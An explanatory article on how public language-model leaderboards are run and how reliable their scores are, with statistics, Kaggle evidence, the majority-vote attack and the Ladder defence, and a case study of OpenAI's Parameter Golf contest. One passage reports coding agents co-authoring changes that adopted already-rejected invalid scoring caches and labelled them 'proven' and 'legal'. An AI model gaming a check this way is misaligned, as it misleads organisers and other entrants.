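# Public leaderboards for language models: how they are run and what their scores are worth

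## What a public leaderboard is and how one is run

A public leaderboard is a web page that ranks machine-learning systems by their score on a shared test. Anyone who meets its rules may enter a system. Many leaderboards now rank language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, says in its *Leaderboards documentation* that people mostly use them to pick a model for a particular job. Chief executives also recite benchmark scores to shareholders, writes Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

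A leaderboard has five parts: a task, a set of test questions, a scoring program, entry rules and a displayed ranking. In SWE-bench Verified, a leaderboard for coding, the task is to repair a reported fault in a real Python project. The test questions are 500 such faults out of an original 2,294. Human annotators working with the SWE-bench team checked that each fault was clearly described, had correct tests and could be solved with the information given. The scoring program runs those tests on the repaired code. An evaluation harness is the software that poses the questions, reads the answers and computes the score. The entry rules for the full leaderboard allow any coding system, so an entry may be a language model plus a good deal of other software. A separate view runs every model inside the same simple program so that people can compare the models alone. The displayed ranking orders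 entries by the percentage of tasks solved.

Researchers have tested pattern-recognition programs this way since the late 1950s, by Hardt's account, though the practice lay dormant through the 1970s and took off only in the late 1980s. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle, a site for prediction contests with prizes, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017, as Bönisch and Losaria (2025) recount in *Kaggle Chronicles*. Elsewhere, record-keeping long stayed informal. Search-engine researchers kept the results for one of their benchmarks, BEIR, in an online spreadsheet that fell into disuse, and then copied figures from paper to paper, sometimes for different subsets of its 18 datasets. Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Resources for Brewing BEIR*, replaced this with an official leaderboard. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard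 Operations (LBOps)*, counted 1,045 leaderboards for large models.

### What entrants hand over

Leaderboards differ most in what the entrant hands over, because that settles what the organiser can check.

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for models that anyone could download. Entrants submitted their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, and Hugging Face ran every model on its own computers. Its *FAQ* gives this as a reason for excluding commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an API, a connection for sending questions to a model without having a copy of it. The owner of such a model can change it at any time, so a score from March may not apply to the model available in June.

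In Kaggle's classic contests, by contrast, entrants receive the test questions without the answers, run their own models and submit a list of predictions, which Kaggle scores against the withheld answers. (In some contests they submit code, and Kaggle runs it.) Scoring a list takes almost no computation, so a contest can accept a great many entries. But the organiser doesn't learn how the predictions were made and, as Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder*, cannot retrain the model on other data to see whether the result holds up. Kaggle's main precaution is to show entrants a public score on one part of the test set and decide the final ranking by a private score on the rest.

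Chatbot Arena fits the definition less neatly, since it has no fixed questions or answer key. Developers give the site access to a model. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. This format is famous but rare. Zhao and colleagues found pairwise comparison on only 27 of their 1,045 leaderboards.

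In Parameter Golf, a contest for very small language models that OpenAI ran in the spring of 2026, entrants submitted the code that produces a model, along with a training log and a short write-up, so the organiser could train the model again from scratch. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that staff reproduced every entry on the leaderboard for record scores. This is about as strong a check as an organiser can make, but it takes a lot of resources. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, found 61 officially verified scores among 1,810 entries, although some of the others belonged to a separate track for experiments.

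On the most common kind of leaderboard, the operators only collect scores that other people have measured. This was true of 644 of the 1,045 leaderboards that Zhao and colleagues examined, about 62%. Most of those pages were on Papers With Code, a site where any registered user could add, change or delete a result. Such a page can be a useful index to the literature, but the reliability of its scores depends on the people who entered them.

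### One entry, from upload to rank

A team that wanted its model on the Open LLM Leaderboard first uploaded the weights to Hugging Face's site and then filled in a form. A public request file recorded who had submitted the model and how far the evaluation had got. The team also chose whether the harness should format the questions as a chat. Hugging Face accepted only models that ran on a stable version of its software library, because it did not want strangers' code running on its machines.

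The model then went into a queue. When its turn came, the harness ran the model on the test questions, compared its answers with the key and saved the results, including a breakdown that anyone could inspect. Sometimes a model disappeared from the queue, usually because the run had failed, most often due to a corrupted file or a wrong setting. The team had to look up the request file to find out what had happened.

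Before displaying a model's score on a test, Hugging Face rescaled the percentage of right answers so that random guessing counted as zero. On a test with four choices per question, a raw 25% became 0 and a raw 62.5% became 50. Hugging Face then ranked models by the average of their rescaled scores. Users could still flag a model that they believed had trained on the test questions or was an uncredited copy of someone else's, and the submitter could respond in a public discussion thread.

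Many errors can occur in this process without anybody cheating. Zhao and colleagues reported problems to leaderboard operators during 2024 and confirmed 476 cases. One leaderboard listed hundreds of scores as −1, an impossible value, and another listed the size of hundreds of models as zero.

### Two questions about validity

Even if the harness works and the published score is correct, the model might not do as well on new questions of the same kind. Questions of that kind also might not measure the ability that people infer from the score. A leaderboard can have either problem without the other.

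Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. Even if a model did equally well on a thousand new word problems, someone could still doubt that it was reasoning. The paper also discusses AIME, a contest for school students who may not use calculators. AIME problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, and adding more problems in the same style would not reveal that weakness.

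Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. This percentage is rough, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, but the true share would be acceptable only if the error were very large.

Most of what follows is about the narrower issue of fresh questions, because it can be analysed with arithmetic and because it is the issue most directly affected by how a leaderboard is run, through the number of entries, the secrecy of the questions and the choice of which scores to publish.

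### The standard error of a score

Take a coding system that solves 396 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a pass rate of 79.2%. With another 500 tasks of the same kind it would probably have solved a few more or a few less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an unlimited pool, and the true score as the average over that whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. For questions that are simply right or wrong it is

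SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the pass rate and n the number of questions. Here that gives √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500), or 0.018, which is 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 75.6% to 82.8%. Since n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

The leaders have long since passed 79.2%. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4%. The standard error is smaller at these scores, around 0.8 points, but the gaps are smaller too, and first and second place were three tasks apart. Because both models faced the same 500 tasks, it is better to compare them question by question, as Miller recommends, and only the tasks where their results differ carry any information. Even on the assumption most favourable to the leader,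 that it solved everything its rival solved and three tasks more, the order could easily be luck, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four.

The formula holds only for independent questions. SWE-bench draws its tasks from just 12 Python projects, and a model that handles one project's code well will probably do well on most of the tasks from it. Miller shows how much this can matter using DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. So for SWE-bench Verified, 1.8 points is more likely too small than too large.

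Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant. That share will vary with the size of the test and how far apart the models' scores are. In 2024, Chatbot Arena showed this uncertainty in its default ranking by making a model's rank one plus the number of models that were statistically better, so models too close to separate could share a place.

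### Tuning, overfitting and contamination

The standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from chance in which questions were drawn. It is the right measure of a score's uncertainty only when the test questions had no influence on how anyone built or chose the model, and on a leaderboard that stays open for months, they often do. Three invented examples, each starting from a model that scores 70%, show what can happen.

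Suppose a team tries five values for the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. It keeps the value that does best on its own practice questions, and its leaderboard score rises to 73%. The model also gets 73% on fresh questions, so the gain is real. Changing settings or combining known methods to improve a score is called tuning. OpenAI says some of the strongest results in Parameter Golf came from careful tuning of existing components.

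A different team leaves its model unchanged and submits a hundred versions of the instructions that precede each question, differing by only a word or two. It keeps the version with the best score on the leaderboard, 73%. On fresh questions the model still gets 70%. The extra three points are overfitting to the test, because they came from wording that happened to suit these particular questions. The team could do this using only the scores, without seeing any answers.

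In the last case, the team trains its model in the usual way on data collected from the web, which happens to include a page with the test answers. The model scores 85% on the leaderboard and 70% on fresh questions. This problem, called contamination, can occur with only one submission, and the team may not know about it. The risk is obvious for a test like SWE-bench, whose tasks come from public code repositories that also contain the accepted repairs.

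Tuning and overfitting are easy to confuse because a team that tunes against the leaderboard's own questions will usually overfit to them somewhat. According to *Record submissions*, a page of the Parameter Golf contest's documentation, entrants were free to adjust the settings of their training algorithm over many runs, but could be disqualified for trying one random seed after another until they found a lucky one. This distinction is sensible because a better setting, unlike a lucky seed, will also help in later runs.

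Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Hardt (2025) takes the law seriously in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that leaderboards have worked better than the law would suggest. The evidence comes from image recognition, where accuracy figures seldom carry over from one dataset to another but the ranking of models often does. When researchers retrained the main models of the period on ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, the ranking stayed the same. Hardt is less hopeful about language models, because they train on unknown portions of the web and because adding a few weak models to a leaderboard that combines many tasks can change the order at the top.

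## Entry rules and the review of submissions: the Parameter Golf contest

Parameter Golf ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026. OpenAI asked entrants to train the best small language model they could within fixed limits on size and time, and gave them a simple baseline model, the data and a scoring script. The contest took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each entry was a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared collection of files, and anyone could read it, comment on it or copy it. The organisers' rulings and the entrants' objections are also public, so outsiders can see how the organisers applied the rules to awkward cases.

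### The limits on an entry

The training code and compressed weights together could take up at most 16,000,000 bytes. Training could last up to ten minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres, and evaluation could last another ten. The limit on evaluation mattered because entrants could change how the model read the test text, and a slower method could produce a better score. The baseline cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and predicts, so the tokens at the start of each block had almost no preceding text as context. Overlapping the blocks gave each scored token 960 tokens of context. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this improved the score by 0.032 bits per byte without changing the model, but required sixteen times as much computation.

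The test text was a fixed part of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. It was public, so entrants could score their models on it as often as they liked before submitting, which made overfitting easy.

In its terms, OpenAI asked entrants for the weights, the settings and a script to run everything, in addition to the code, log and write-up. The code had to be under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, so an entrant could take the leading entry, change one part and submit the result. Entries that aimed for the best score went on a record track, separate from the experiments.

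### Bits per byte

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives the token that actually comes a probability of 1/2, an ideal compression program working from the model's predictions needs one bit to store that token. At a probability of 1/8 it needs three. Bits per byte (BPB) adds up these costs over the whole text and divides by the text's length:

BPB = −Σ log₂ p_t / B

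Here p_t is the probability that the model gave to the actual token at position t, and B is the number of bytes in the text. A lower score is better. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte, so the baseline's score of 1.2244 corresponds to compressing the text to about 15% of its original size.

Researchers more often give a model's loss per token in nats, which use the natural logarithm in place of base 2. The conversion is

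nats per token = BPB × ln 2 × bytes per token

The baseline had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and each token covered about 2.4 bytes of text on average. Its loss was therefore 1.2244 × 0.693 × 2.4, or about 2.04 nats per token.

The contest measured loss per byte because entrants could choose their own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the average token covers about 3.7 bytes. A model with that vocabulary that compressed the text exactly as well as the baseline would have a loss of 3.14 nats per token, and would look much worse than the baseline on a leaderboard that ranked by loss per token.

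This only works if everyone counts the bytes of the original text. An entry by romeerp, which OpenAI singled out for praise, used special tokens to mark capital letters. Counting the bytes of the rewritten text could have increased B and improved the score without improving the model, so romeerp kept a separate count of the original bytes.

According to Runpod, the cloud company that supplied computing power for the contest, a new record also had to improve on the standing one by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show significance at p below 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the new recipe were no better. Runs of the same recipe differ because training involves random choices, which depend on a number called the seed. Runpod said three runs were usually enough.

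With the baseline's tokenizer, 0.005 nats per token is about 0.003 BPB. The significance test covers a different source of chance variation from the standard error of a test score. It can show that a recipe reliably does better on this text when retrained, but not that it would do better on other web pages, because every run uses the same text.

### Entrants, computing credits and job interviews

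OpenAI counted more than 1,000 participants and more than 2,000 submissions. Runpod sponsored $1 million of computing, which mattered because few hobbyists have eight H100s. At launch, The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that top performers might get job interviews. OpenAI wanted to recruit a few early-career researchers that June and was open to students and Olympiad winners.

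OpenAI promised much less in the contest's terms, which mention no prize money and leave any opportunities to its sole discretion, "regardless of any results displayed on the leaderboard." The terms also describe the display of ranks as "for entertainment purposes only." That is odd for a leaderboard on which people hoped to earn an interview, but it left OpenAI free to hire someone whose failed experiment was more impressive than another entrant's record. OpenAI later wrote that finding talent had been one of its goals and that the contest had served that goal well.

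OpenAI wrote in its results post that the contest lasted eight weeks, but the dates in the contest's terms span 43 days, just over six weeks. The post, which also appeared under the longer title *What Parameter Golf taught us about AI-assisted research* (2026), came out on May 12, almost exactly eight weeks after the launch. Perhaps the longer figure includes the time staff spent reviewing entries after the deadline.

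### Which test-time training counted as fair

A model's weights normally stay fixed during evaluation, but in test-time training the program keeps updating them as it works through the test. The organisers allowed one form of this, although training on the test text sounds like cheating.

In the permitted form, known as score-first, the program predicts a stretch of text, records the score, and then trains on that stretch before moving on to the next. Every prediction therefore depends only on text that the program has already scored. A good reason to accept this is that the score still corresponds to a compressed file that someone could unpack. They would recover the text from the beginning, and could make the same updates to the model from the part already recovered.

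An early entry by samacqua made small adjustments to the model after scoring each chunk of a document, and discarded them when a new document began. OpenAI considered such methods valid but said they needed careful review.

Most entrants went by their GitHub usernames, and those who thought they had beaten the record usually began their entry's title with "Record". By March 25, minh-stakc had submitted *Record* (2026), whose model went over each document five times and scored every chunk on each pass. Only the scores from the last pass counted. Test-time training cut the model's BPB from 1.1264 to 0.8186. An organiser posting as valerio-oai closed the entry, calling the method "equivalent to training on test."

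The next day aamodbhatt, in *Record* (2026), submitted an entry that went through the text once, building a table of token sequences, then rescored the early chunks with the fuller table. Its reported score was 0.118, while standard evaluation of the same models gave about 1.16. The entry's checklist had a ticked box for score-first evaluation. This was true in a narrow sense, because the program scored each chunk before learning from it, but the final result used a later score for some of those chunks. On the second pass the program was predicting tokens it had trained on during the first, so valerio-oai closed this entry as well.

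Other cases were harder to judge. *Return to the Competition*, by an entrant who writes as anthonymaio, describes a dispute over SLOT, a method that fits a small correction to the model's predictions for each window of text. The standard version fitted the correction to the last 96 tokens of the window and then scored those same tokens. One test for this is to replace a token and check whether the model's probabilities for that position change. If they do, the model has used the token it was meant to predict. Entrants then argued over whether a variant that learned only from the preceding context was legal. anthonymaio, whose own entry was at stake, complained that the leaderboard was far behind the competition and that nobody knew which entries the organisers would rule out.

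Some doubtful entries stayed on the leaderboard. Accepted entry 1530 prepared its code for evaluation by running a few training steps on real test tokens. In the discussion of *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, a draft by cocohearts, who maintained the rankings in April, the entrant codemath3000 pointed out that this resembled a pattern others had already flagged as improper. samacqua had confirmed that the effect was no larger than the normal variation between runs and had offered to use artificial tokens instead. The final update kept the entry. That seems reasonable if the effect was that small, although small effects were deciding records by then.

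### How a hashed cache produces a false score

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. As a program works through a text, it can count which token followed each short sequence in the part already scored and mix those counts into the model's predictions. The counts should help somewhat because web pages repeat cookie notices and menus. Using them this way is compatible with score-first evaluation.

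The problem came from how programs stored and used the counts. A separate entry for every sequence would take a lot of memory, so many entrants used hashing, in which a formula assigns each sequence to one of a fixed number of slots. Unrelated sequences can share a slot, and their counts are then added together. To score a position, the program looked up only the slot for the preceding tokens followed by the token that actually came next. If other sequences had inflated that count, the correct token got too high a probability. The program never checked whether the wrong tokens would have got high probabilities too.

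Suppose only four tokens are possible, and the program gives a probability of 0.6 to whichever one it looks up. The loss on the correct token appears to be −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. But the program would have given 0.6 to each of the other three as well, so the four numbers sum to 2.4, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1. Dividing each by 2.4 gives 0.25, and the loss becomes 2 bits, the same as for a blind guess among four options. The apparent improvement of 1.26 bits equals log₂ 2.4 and comes entirely from using numbers that sum to more than 1.

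On March 26, RoyiRa's *Record* (2026) reported a score of 0.1003 with several such caches. The same models scored 1.127 without the caches or test-time training. A true score of 0.1003 would mean compressing ordinary web text about eightyfold. valerio-oai rejected the entry because the caches did not renormalise the probabilities correctly and the program looked ahead to the correct token when deciding how to mix the predictions. GitHub's list of the contest's *Pull requests* (2026) shows that others claimed even lower scores on March 27. One entry reported 0.0881 and another 0.00000035, a rate at which a gigabyte of text would fit into 44 bytes.

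RoyiRa's entry had passed all the contest's simple numerical checks. It was under 16 million bytes, trained in 582 seconds and finished evaluation in at most 593.3 of its 600 seconds. The scores from its three seeds were within 0.0001 of each other, so it would also easily have passed a significance test at p below 0.01. But a fault in the scoring code recurs on every run, so the organisers had to understand what the code did, because rerunning it would reproduce the false score.

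An implausibly low score attracts attention, but a faulty cache that contributed only a little to each prediction could have produced a score of 1.05 that looked like good engineering. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected leakage, but this cutoff cannot remove invalid scores that look plausible. Their high estimates for n-gram methods may therefore include some invalid gains. None of the scores below 1.0 in their data had official verification.

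### Coding agents as entrants

The vast majority of entrants told OpenAI that they had used coding agents, programs that write and run code with limited supervision. OpenAI was pleased that the agents let people set up experiments quickly and try speculative ideas. It also found that many submissions were small changes to entries already leading the contest. When an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its idea and built on it.

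On March 26, an entrant's project notes, which link to a Claude coding session, described aamodbhatt's two-pass method as "likely legal" and prioritised building an n-gram system over improving the model. Two days later, after valerio-oai had rejected RoyiRa's caches, newjordan pushed a change that adopted one of them and described it as "proven" and "legal". The change listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a co-author. The March 29 notes of another project with Claude as a co-author recorded that the organisers had closed all of its cache-based targets, and the project switched to accepted entries. At least some of the people and agents doing the copying learned of the rulings, but an organiser's comment under one pull request was easy to miss.

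On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many for staff to read while keeping the leaderboard up to date. They built a triage tool on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor new entries and flag some for human review. Entrants also helped. notapplica and a coding agent published a running bulletin for much of the contest, and other people made tools that let beginners check an entry against the rules. OpenAI has not published the triage tool's error rate, so it is hard to say how many invalid entries it missed or how many valid ones it delayed.

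Under the contest's terms, OpenAI will not accept submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means." Read literally, this clause could exclude a large share of the entries, since agents wrote much of the code. OpenAI evidently didn't apply it that way, and it praised entrants for their use of agents. Even the commits that updated the leaderboard in late April list Codex as a co-author. The clause may come from older contest rules meant to stop people from flooding a form with automatic entries.

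Some research groups used the contest to test systems that conduct experiments on their own. *ScientistOne* (2026) presents one such system and includes Parameter Golf among its tests because the contest was new and still running. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a team of agents that started from a public record of 1.0810 and reached 1.0722. One promising change did not fit under the size limit, so between steps 587 and 596 of their search the agents saved the necessary 2,056 bytes elsewhere in the entry. The result clearly improved on the starting recipe, though the best verified entry had reached 1.058 by the end of the contest.

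### A looser test for records

By late April the organisers had stopped applying the original test for records. In *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix*, merged on April 29, cocohearts (2026) reviewed entries 1494 to 1908 using a cutoff of p < 0.25. This raised the chance that a recipe no better than the record would pass from at most about one in a hundred to about one in four, and there were many near-copies of the leading recipe. The update does not include a reason for the change.

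The new top entry, number 1855, shows how small the differences had become. Its submitter, codemath3000, had reported three runs with an average of 1.06108, against 1.06145 for the previous leader. Those runs alone gave a p-value of about 0.325, too high even for the looser cutoff. Another entrant, okezue, had independently trained the recipe three more times. codemath3000 combined all six runs, which had an average of 1.060755, and calculated

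t = 0.000695 / 0.000547 ≈ 1.27

The gap between the averages, divided by its standard error, gives a p-value of about 0.13. cocohearts accepted the argument and put the entry at the top of the leaderboard. The final version of the update instead used a later rerun of the previous leader, which gave a p-value of 0.188.

Adding okezue's runs was reasonable because they were someone else's test of the same recipe. Still, adding data and retesting after a failed test makes a lucky pass more likely. The gain was also too small for the original rule, which required 0.005 nats. By codemath3000's conversion, it was about 0.0015 nats. The best and worst of the six runs were 0.0024 BPB apart, more than three times the claimed improvement.

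Establishing such a gain at the old standard would have been expensive. If the true gain was 0.0007 BPB and runs of one recipe typically varied by 0.0008, each of the two recipes would have needed about fifteen runs to give an expected p-value near 0.01. Each run occupied eight H100s for up to twenty minutes, including evaluation. The organisers chose to keep recording small steps rather than wait for a larger improvement, so the order of neighbouring entries is uncertain.

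Some of the late records were stronger. Entry 1529 beat the previous record with a p-value of 0.001. CodeSOTA's *Clickable claim · C-PG-1514* (2026), a page on a site that tracks published results, lists another accepted entry at 0.020, which would have narrowly missed the original cutoff.

Entrants also disputed which entries came first. An entry was a record only if it beat the best accepted score at the time, but entrants could change a pull request after opening it. Entry 1518 opened with a worse score than entry 1529 and improved later. An early draft of the rankings included 1518 and left out 1529. After entrants objected, cocohearts added 1529, and at one stage the entrant msisovic complained that a valid row had disappeared. The final version included 1529 and excluded 1518, on the grounds that the code and evidence for 1518's improved score had arrived too late. A leaderboard that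 credits records has to decide which version of an entry existed on which day, a problem that ranking only current scores would avoid.

The same update excluded other entries for exceeding the size limit, leaking test text, duplicating earlier work or lacking evidence. The review still had gaps. One entrant asked whether anyone would look at entries numbered below 1400, some of which had held the best score when they appeared. Another entrant, simon-marcus, had a better score than the new leader on each of the same three seeds, but the entry was number 1925, just outside the range that cocohearts had checked.

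Runpod names codemath3000 as the winner, with a score of 1.0565. Paudel and Sheshappanavar give 1.058 as the best verified score within the deadline, and mention a 1.057 entry submitted on May 1, which OpenAI accepted. That entry is probably codemath3000's, with the score rounded to three decimals. It may still have met the deadline, which the terms set at 4:59:59 p.m. Pacific Standard Time on April 30, when it was already May 1 in Universal Time.

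## Hidden test sets and repeated submission

Parameter Golf's test text was public, but many organisers hide their test answers, so entrants have to submit a model to find out its score. This stops entrants from copying the answers or training on them, but every score the organiser returns reveals a little about the answers.

Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes/no answers. An entrant submits a list of guesses, then changes one guess and resubmits. If the score goes up by 1/4,000, or 0.00025, the new guess is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. Kaggle typically rounded scores to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt studied it, so a change that small was easy to see. By repeating this for each question, the entrant would know every answer after 4,001 submissions without training a model.

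Few organisers would accept 4,001 nearly identical lists, but an entrant can gain a lot from far fewer. Adaptive reuse means choosing the next entry based on the scores that earlier entries got on the same test, and it can make errors grow quickly. If an entrant settles on k entries before seeing any scores, and the test has n questions, the largest gap between a measured score and the true one is on the order of √(log k / n), as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. With adaptive reuse, the gap can reach √(k / n). Going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises √(log k / n) by about 40% but makes √(k / n) ten times as large.

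### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that reaches this larger error. It requires no model and no look at the questions:

1. Write many lists of answers, tossing a fair coin for every question.
2. Submit each list and note its public score.
3. Throw away the lists that scored half or less.
4. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

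Suppose a contest has 300 yes/no questions, of which 100 count towards the public score, and an entrant submits 200 random lists of answers. The lists get 50 of the public questions right on average, give or take about five. The entrant keeps the lists that get 51 or more, of which there are around 92, with an average score of 54.3. Each of these lists therefore has a 54.3% chance of being right on any one public question. Because all 92 are slightly more likely to be right than wrong, their majority answer is right about 80% of the time, and a final entry made up of the majority answers has a public score of about 80%.

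On the other 200 questions the lists are still random guesses, because those questions had no effect on which lists the entrant kept. The majority vote gets about half of them right. It would do no better on fresh questions, so its true accuracy is still one half. Only the last of the 201 entries used earlier scores.

As long as the gain is small, it is about 0.23 × √(k / n) for k entries and n public questions, so doubling it takes four times as many entries. With 4,000 public questions, 400 random entries would raise the public score from 50% to about 57%, and 1,600 would raise it to about 64%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public answers and 8,000 others, and the attacker didn't need to know which were which. The public score moved well away from 50%, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to it.

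Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each published score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a computational notebook, applies the same idea to Kaggle's Heritage Health Prize (2011–2013) without access to the contest's data.

### The public and private split

Kaggle's main defence is its split between public and private scores. Entrants answer both sets of questions, shuffled together. The server computes both scores immediately but withholds the private one until the contest closes (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019).

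This protects the final ranking. The entry in the example would drop from 80% to about 50% when Kaggle revealed the private scores, and its author would win nothing. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which examines how contestants can exploit returned scores, also recommends ranking people only on test examples for which the system has never reported accuracy.

The public ranking is still unreliable while the contest runs, which matters if anyone uses it to choose a model. The private set also works only once, because entrants can adapt to its scores after the organiser publishes them. A leaderboard that stays open for years would therefore need a steady supply of new private questions. The split also doesn't remove the effect of luck. When many entries are nearly equal, the one with the best private score probably benefited from the particular questions drawn, an effect known as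 the winner's curse.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's alternative is to make the public score itself harder to exploit. They call it the Ladder. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and then follows these rules:

1. Score the first entry, round the result to the nearest multiple of η, and publish it as the best score.
2. Score each later entry privately.
3. If the new score beats the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
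4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

If the step is one percentage point and the published best is 72%, an entrant who scores 72.6% sees only 72%, as does an entrant who scores 40%. A score of 73.4% changes the published best to 73%.

In the majority-vote attack, the entrant has to know which random lists did slightly better than half, and the Ladder mostly keeps this hidden. The published best can change only about 1/η times, or 100 times with a one-point step, because scores can't go above 100%. Someone who submits 10,000 entries learns only when those changes happened and what the new values were. Blum and Hardt count all the histories an entrant could see and prove that there are too few to encode much about the answers.

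They define a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published best score and the true score of the best entry so far. Leaving out constant factors, they find:

Ladder: error at most (log k / n)^(1/3)

Exact scores: error can reach √(k / n)

Going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises the Ladder's bound by about 26%, while the possible error with exact scores grows tenfold. But the Ladder's bound shrinks more slowly as the test gets longer. Halving it takes eight times as many questions, compared with four for an ordinary standard error. With k entries and n questions, no mechanism can have a worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n). This limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a better mechanism may be possible.

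Blum and Hardt's guarantee covers only the best score so far, though an organiser might want an accurate score for every entry. This restriction lets them avoid a limit shown in earlier work. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can give accurate scores to many more than n² adaptively chosen entries.

Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step itself. It compares the new entry with the previous best question by question and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. This corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.15, much looser than Parameter Golf's original 0.01, but they treat it as a rule of thumb because the usual theory of significance tests does not cover adaptive reuse. In their simulation, they adapted the attack to this version by keeping every list that set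 a new best. The resulting error was no larger than would be expected from luck among that many random lists. New bests quickly become rare, so only about seven in a series of 1,000 random lists would set one.

They also replayed the 1,785 valid submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. Among the top ten, the Ladder swapped sixth and eighth place in the private ranking and reordered fifth to seventh in the public one. These changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the ranking. On the private data, only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the public leader after a correction for the number of comparisons.

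### What happened on Kaggle

The theory describes the worst an entrant could do. Roelofs and colleagues studied what entrants actually do, using 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. For every submission they had the public score, which the entrant could see and adapt to, and the private score, which was hidden until the contest ended. If entrants were overfitting to the public questions, their public scores would keep rising while their private scores stalled.

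In 33 of the 34 contests that ranked entries by plain accuracy, public and private scores rose together. The researchers then looked at only the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public questions. Among these, public and private scores differed by about one percentage point in two of the four largest contests. Public scores were higher in an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions and lower in a speech recognition contest.

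The strictest check asked how often a random split of the questions would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. This could mean some overfitting. But many entrants use the same software and make the same errors, so their gaps are not independent. Also, on a test with 200,000 questions, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

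Five of the 34 contests had unusually large average gaps. One had not split its questions at random. The other four had very little data: one had 90 public questions, two had 100 and 209 private questions respectively, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

This is good evidence that ordinary competition causes little overfitting, even with as many as 35,247 submissions, but weaker evidence about what would happen without Kaggle's rules. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable, but Kaggle restricted how often people could submit and chose winners by their private scores. Inflating the public score would therefore have wasted a contestant's submissions, while on a leaderboard with no private set it would bring first place.

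Bönisch and Losaria, in their study of fifteen years of Kaggle, put the average discrepancy between public and private scores at 5–10%. This looks worse than the earlier result, but it measures something else. For each contest they calculated

discrepancy = average of |public − private| / (highest public − lowest public)

The discrepancy is measured relative to the range of public scores, so if those ran from 50% to 90%, a discrepancy of 5% would be two percentage points. The formula also ignores the direction of the gap, so it counts bad luck along with overfitting, and one very low score can reduce the discrepancy by widening the range. The figure is therefore not the share of a score that comes from overfitting.

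The exceptions included a contest to forecast Walmart sales, in which many leading teams multiplied their predictions by between 1.02 and 1.05 because this improved the public score. Sales had risen every June for five years, but they did not rise in June 2016, and some teams that had not used a multiplier climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places. In a stock-price contest run by the trading firm Optiver, public scores became almost perfect, while private scores, which came from later market data, improved only slightly. A brain tumour contest had only about 310 samples, and its scores were hardly distinguishable from guessing. In the first two contests, the private data came from a different period, so adaptive reuse was only part of the problem.

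### Why ordinary entrants overfit so little

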